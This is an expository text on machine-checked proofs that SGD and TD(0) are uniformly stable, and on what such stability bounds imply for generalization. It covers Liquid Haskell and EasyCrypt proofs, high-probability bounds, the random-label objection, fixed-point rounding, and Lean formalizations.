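The proofs described so far concern programs in a small mathematical language. In *Safe Couplings*, Vasilenko, Vazou and Barthe (2022) verified SGD and TD(0) as programs in Haskell, a language used for ordinary software. They used Liquid Haskell, which lets a programmer attach logical conditions to types, such as requiring a number to be between 0 and 1, and checks those conditions with an automatic solver.

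Their SGD program is 22 lines long and its proof is 251. Liquid Haskell checked the proof in 51 seconds on a laptop-class processor. The proof rewrites the uniform draw as a choice between two branches. With probability 1/n the program takes the differing example, and otherwise it draws from the shared ones. A proof rule averages the distances in the two branches, so each step adds at most 2αL/n to the expected distance.

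The checked result is narrower than the one in EasyCrypt in two ways. The model has one parameter instead of d, and the bound is on the distance between the trained parameters, so one still has to multiply by L to bound the loss. The solver treats numbers as exact reals, although the code runs on rounded ones.

Vasilenko and colleagues also assume more of the argument. They take as axioms the two inequalities worked out at the start of this section, which bound how one update changes the distance when the runs draw the same example and when they draw different ones. The convex proof derives these inequalities from convexity and smoothness, which Vasilenko and colleagues do not state in Liquid Haskell. The library's basic rules for couplings are also axioms, and the paper justifies them with a separate soundness proof for discrete distributions.

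As printed, the two axioms about updates are too strong because they are equalities. Under the first, an update on the same example leaves the distance exactly unchanged, but for the loss in the hand-run case the distance halves. Under the second, an update on two examples adds exactly 2αL to the distance, even if the examples are the same. The axioms therefore contradict each other whenever αL is positive, and any bound can be proved from a contradiction. Replacing "equals" with "is at most" removes the conflict, and upper bounds are enough for the proof. Vasilenko and Vazou (2022) published the code in an artifact, also titled *Safe Couplings*, so anyone can make this change and rerun the check.

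The TD(0) proof takes 128 lines and makes no assumptions about gradients, because the algorithm doesn't use gradients. Its result is also stronger than the one by Aguirre and colleagues. Vasilenko and colleagues set out to bound the average gap between two runs, but found to their surprise that they could pair the runs so that the gap shrinks by the factor k^N in every possible pair.

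## What does a verified stability bound guarantee about performance on new data?

If a training algorithm is ε-uniformly stable, its expected generalization gap is at most ε. Barthe and colleagues take this theorem from learning theory. They formally prove stability but report no formal proof of the theorem itself. Bousquet and Elisseeff had proved it for deterministic algorithms, and Hardt and colleagues wrote out the version for randomized ones.

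### Swapping one example

The examples in the training set S = (z₁, …, zₙ) and one extra example z′ are all drawn independently from the same source. S⁽ⁱ⁾ is S with zᵢ replaced by z′. The averages below are over both the data and the algorithm's random choices.

1. The expected loss on training example i is E[ℓ(zᵢ, A(S))].
2. Since zᵢ and z′ are independent draws from one source, exchanging them does not change the average. The expected loss in step 1 therefore equals E[ℓ(z′, A(S⁽ⁱ⁾))].
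3. The expected loss on new data is E[ℓ(z′, A(S))], because S does not contain z′.
4. S and S⁽ⁱ⁾ are adjacent, so by stability, with z′ as the test example, the averages in steps 2 and 3 differ by at most ε.
5. This holds for every i, so it also holds for the average over i, which is the expected training loss.

The bound can be exact. The spam filter that stores its training emails has ε = 1/2, and its gap is also 1/2.

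Step 2 fails if the new data come from a different source, for example because spammers have changed their wording since the training emails arrived. The stability bound still holds on the new emails, since it covers every possible test example. But it guarantees only that replacing one training email would have barely changed the loss on them, which could still be high.

The theorem also does not guarantee a low training loss. An algorithm that always returns w₀, regardless of its data, has ε = 0, the best possible value, but learns nothing.

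For convex losses, Hardt and colleagues bound the training loss with a classical convergence result. They average the parameters over the whole run instead of using the final values, which halves the stability bound to αTL²/n for a constant step size α. If the run starts within distance D of the best parameters for the training set, the expected training loss exceeds its minimum by at most D²/(2αT) + αL²/2. Longer training lowers the first term but raises the stability bound. With D = L = 1, 10,000 examples and 10,000 steps, α ≈ 0.0058 minimizes the sum of the two bounds. The training loss is then within about 0.0115 of its minimum on average, and the expected gap between training loss and loss on new data is at most 0.0058.

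Computers have begun to check convergence theorems too. In *The Exact Time-Uniform Rate Frontier for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Li, Chen and Wang (2026) determined how fast SGD can be guaranteed to approach the minimum of a smooth convex function, and supplied a formalization in the proof assistant Lean. Their bound holds at all steps at once with any chosen probability below 1, so it still holds if someone stops training when the results look good. After t steps the bound can be of order (log t)^((1+c)/2)/√t for any c > 0, but no schedule of step sizes fixed in advance achieves √(log t / t).

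### From the average to one training set

The theorem bounds an average over training sets, but a practitioner has only one training set. Suppose an algorithm always returns w₀, which misclassifies half of all emails. Its error rate on a particular training set of 10,000 emails typically differs from 1/2 by about 0.005, but its expected gap is 0 because the positive and negative differences cancel in the average.

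A high-probability bound covers all but a small fraction δ of training sets. The oldest way to prove one uses McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far a function of n independent draws is likely to stray from its average when changing any one draw has little effect. If losses lie between 0 and 1, replacing one training example changes the gap by at most c = 2ε + 1/n. The gap then exceeds its average by more than c·√(n ln(1/δ)/2) with probability at most δ. For n = 50,000, ε = 0.013 and δ = 0.01, this margin is about 9, which is useless because the gap cannot exceed 1. The bound is useful only if ε is far below 1/√n, which is 0.0045 here.

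Vitaly Feldman and Jan Vondrák improved on this in 2018 and 2019, and Olivier Bousquet, Yegor Klochkov and Nikita Zhivotovskiy sharpened the result in 2020. Their bound on the gap is of order

ε · log n · log(1/δ) + √(log(1/δ)/n).

With the same numbers, and ignoring the constant factor, it comes to about 0.66, which is much better than 9 but still about 50 times the bound on the average. The w₀ example shows that the second term is necessary, so the remaining question is whether the log n factor is necessary too. *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* (2026) cites work on "logarithmic-free" bounds, so researchers are evidently still working on this question.

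These bounds treat the algorithm as deterministic. For SGD, they apply to the loss averaged over many runs on the same data. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026), which studies the training of language models on human preferences, points out that ordinary uniform stability is not enough for a high-probability guarantee about a randomized algorithm. It requires the stronger condition that, with high probability over the random draws, the two runs end up close for all adjacent training sets at once.

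This is noticeably harder for SGD to satisfy. With a convex loss, L = 1 and a step size of 0.01, each draw of the differing example can add 0.02 to the difference in loss. In 50,000 draws from 50,000 examples, each example comes up once on average, but the most frequent one typically comes up seven or eight times, so the bound for a single run is about 0.15. An EpRHL proof gives only the average bound of 0.02.

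### Putting numbers in

The table gives the bounds of Hardt and colleagues for 50,000 examples and L = 1, so one pass is 50,000 steps. For a loss between 0 and 1, any bound of 1 or more is uninformative.

| Loss | Step size at step t | 1 pass | 50 passes | 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Non-convex, β = 1 | 1/t | 0.013 | 0.089 | 0.13 |
| Non-convex, β = 10 | 1/t | 0.44 | 15 | 29 |

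The convex bound rises by 0.02 per pass regardless of the number of examples, because a larger training set also means more steps per pass. More data lowers the bound only if the step size or the number of passes also goes down.

The second row looks better than the first, but its step sizes shrink very quickly. The 5 million step sizes sum to 16.0, and the first 100 account for 5.2 of that. With L = 1, the parameters can therefore move at most 16 in total over 100 passes. A constant step size of 0.01 allows that much movement in 1,600 steps.

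The third row shows how sensitive the bound is to β. The 2018 formula, whose constants differ slightly, gives 42.5 after 100 passes instead of 29, and both values are too large to guarantee anything. Reducing the step size to 0.1/t brings the bound back down to 0.04, since its exponent depends on the product βσ, but the parameters can then move at most 1.6 over the entire run.

Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, explain why the non-convex theory needs such small steps. Over a whole run, the growth factors of 1 + αₜβ from shared examples can multiply to about exp(β·Σαₜ). This stays polynomial in T only if the sum of the step sizes grows no faster than log T, as with steps of order 1/t. They note that practitioners rarely use this schedule because it trains slowly. In their test, an 18-layer image network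 trained faster and reached higher accuracy with steps of order 1/√t.

### The random-label objection

The main objection to uniform stability is that it ignores the data. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, including Hardt and Recht, raised it in 2017 in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, with random ones and trained standard networks on the result. The networks still reached zero training error. No model can do better than a 90% error rate on new images with random labels, so the gap between training and test error was 0.9.

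Uniform stability must hold for every training set, including those with random labels, so any valid ε for that training procedure must be at least 0.9 in error rate. The same ε applies when the labels are correct and the gap between training and test error is much smaller, so the bound cannot explain why the network does well on real data.

A small ε also limits how well a training procedure can fit random labels. Let the loss be 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the stated label. With ten classes and random labels, the expected loss on new data is 0.9 for every model. If ε is 0.13, as in the second row of the table, the expected training loss on random labels must be at least 0.77. A training procedure with that guarantee cannot memorize random labels, so it isn't the procedure Zhang and colleagues ran.

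For convex losses, no proof can give a smaller ε without using information about the data, because the toy example with the loss z·w already attains the bound exactly. In 2022 Yikai Zhang and colleagues showed that the analysis by Hardt and colleagues is tight for smooth convex and strongly convex losses but can be improved for non-convex ones. Their non-convex results still need step sizes of order 1/t, according to the comparison by Ma and colleagues.

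The more promising reply is to let the bound depend on the data. Ilja Kuzborskij and Christoph Lampert did this in 2018 by averaging over training sets from the actual data source instead of taking the worst one. Their bound depends on the loss at the starting parameters in the convex case, and on the curvature around them in the non-convex case, so real and random labels can get different bounds. But the source is unknown, so users have to estimate these quantities. In *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026), Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker tried a numerical version on a small two-dimensional dataset and found that it consistently failed to be a valid upper bound.

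They instead certify a particular training run. They start from the observed training set and compute a region that contains every parameter vector the run could have produced if up to k examples had been different. The largest spread in loss over this region bounds the stability for all training sets near the observed one. This requires only that the computed region is bounded, with no assumption of convexity, smoothness or Lipschitz continuity.

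A bound near one training set does not by itself establish anything about the source of the data, so Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker borrow a technique from differential privacy. For every possible training set, they multiply the stability value by e^(−k/√n), where k is the number of places in which that set differs from the observed one. They then take the largest result and multiply it by a correction factor, about 3.9 for 95% confidence, to bound the expected gap.

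In principle, this discount answers the random-label objection. Randomizing the labels of a set like CIFAR-10 changes about 45,000 of them, so the discount is about e^(−201) and the randomized set has no practical effect on the bound.

The bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than other sound bounds in experiments ranging from toy data to classifiers trained on top of language models. They get looser with deeper networks and longer training, because the computed region includes more and more parameters that no run could reach. A loose certificate may therefore be due to the verifier's overestimate rather than the model.

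Ma and colleagues keep the classical approach but restrict the kind of network. In a homogeneous network, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c, so the predicted class depends only on the direction of the weight vector. They therefore measure each step by how much it changes this direction. In their main case, the length of the weight vector shrinks during training, and steps of order 1/√t change the direction only as much as steps of order 1/t would. The classical approach then applies to the 1/√t schedule, which is more realistic.

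Their theorem, however, assumes noisy labels and a training loss that never falls below half of the best achievable expected loss, so it does not cover networks that memorize noisy labels and reach zero training error. They prove that some condition of this kind is necessary, because a model that fits the noise has a gap between training and expected loss that more data will not remove.

### The verified program and real training

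The program that Barthe and colleagues verified also differs from ordinary training code in that it computes with exact real numbers. Rounding can destroy stability. In *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters*, Shin and Park (2026) studied updates that are rounded to the nearest point on a grid. They give a counterexample in which rounding destroys the stability of gradient descent, which uses the average gradient over the whole training set at each step.

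Suppose each example z is 0 or 1, the loss is −z·w, and the step size and grid spacing are both 0.01. Each update raises w by 0.01 times the fraction of ones in the training set, rounded to a multiple of 0.01. With 5,000 ones among 10,000 examples, the update before rounding is 0.005, a tie that their rule rounds to 0, so w never moves. Changing one example from 0 to 1 makes each update round up to 0.01, so after 100 steps w is 1 instead of 0.

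SGD does better because it rounds the gradient of one example at a time, and most steps use an example that both training sets contain. For convex, smooth and Lipschitz losses, Shin and Park prove that its stability bound stays of order T/n if there is one parameter. With two or more parameters, the worst case is of order T²/n because rounding can increase the distance between two runs even when both use the same example. For a fixed number of passes, T²/n grows with the size of the training set.

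The verified program also samples examples differently from most training code. It draws a fresh index at every step, so a single pass misses about 37% of the examples, whereas training code usually shuffles the data and goes through all of it. Hardt and colleagues say their hand proofs work almost unchanged for shuffling. The EpRHL proof would need more work, because it relies on a fresh 1/n chance of drawing the differing example at each iteration.

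The program also has no momentum, a common addition that carries part of each update into later ones. With momentum, a single draw of the differing example keeps pushing the runs apart for many steps. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) addresses this for smooth convex problems, where, according to the paper, researchers did not yet fully understand when the method generalizes. The 2018 proof also does not cover adaptive methods such as Adam, which set the step for each parameter from its past gradients, because the proof allows αₜ to depend on the step number but not on the data.

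### Machine-checked generalization by other routes

Other projects have formalized bounds on the generalization gap itself, mostly without stability. In 2019 Alexander Bagnall and Gordon Stewart presented MLCert, a system in the Coq proof assistant for learning programs with verified generalization guarantees. It handles finite sets of possible models. For a set H of models and losses between 0 and 1, the standard bound says that with probability at least 1 − δ, no model in H has an expected loss more than

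√((ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

above its training loss. It applies to whichever model training picks, so nobody has to analyze SGD. The price is that it counts every model that the parameters could encode. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, a model with 1,000 parameters of 16 bits each gets a bound of 0.33. With 10,000 parameters the bound is 1.05, which is empty.

Sonoda, Kasaura and colleagues (2026), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, formalized a theory that also covers infinite sets of models. Rademacher complexity measures how well the best model in a set can match random plus and minus signs on the training examples. They proved the general high-probability bound, along with McDiarmid's inequality, and applied it to linear predictors with bounded weights. A set of networks that can fit any random labels has close to the maximum complexity, so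 this bound gives no useful guarantee for it either.

The theorem that stability implies generalization has a machine-checked proof in FormalSLT, a Lean library. In *Formal Statistical Learning Theory in Lean 4*, Sneiderman (2026) lists the step that exchanges one training example for a fresh one, the resulting bound on the expected generalization gap, and high-probability versions for bounded losses. The library adds no axioms to Lean's standard ones. AI did part of the work on the library, and *From Agents to Axioms* describes a run of under 62 hours in May 2026 in which machine-written changes had to pass Lean's checks before they were accepted.

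FormalSLT's list of results contains no stability theorem for SGD, and Sneiderman states explicitly that the version described has no generalization theorem for neural networks. The library's current page, *FormalSLT*, states that the library does not claim to verify a machine-learning system from end to end. There is no formal link between the EasyCrypt proof that SGD is stable and the Lean proof that stability limits the expected gap.
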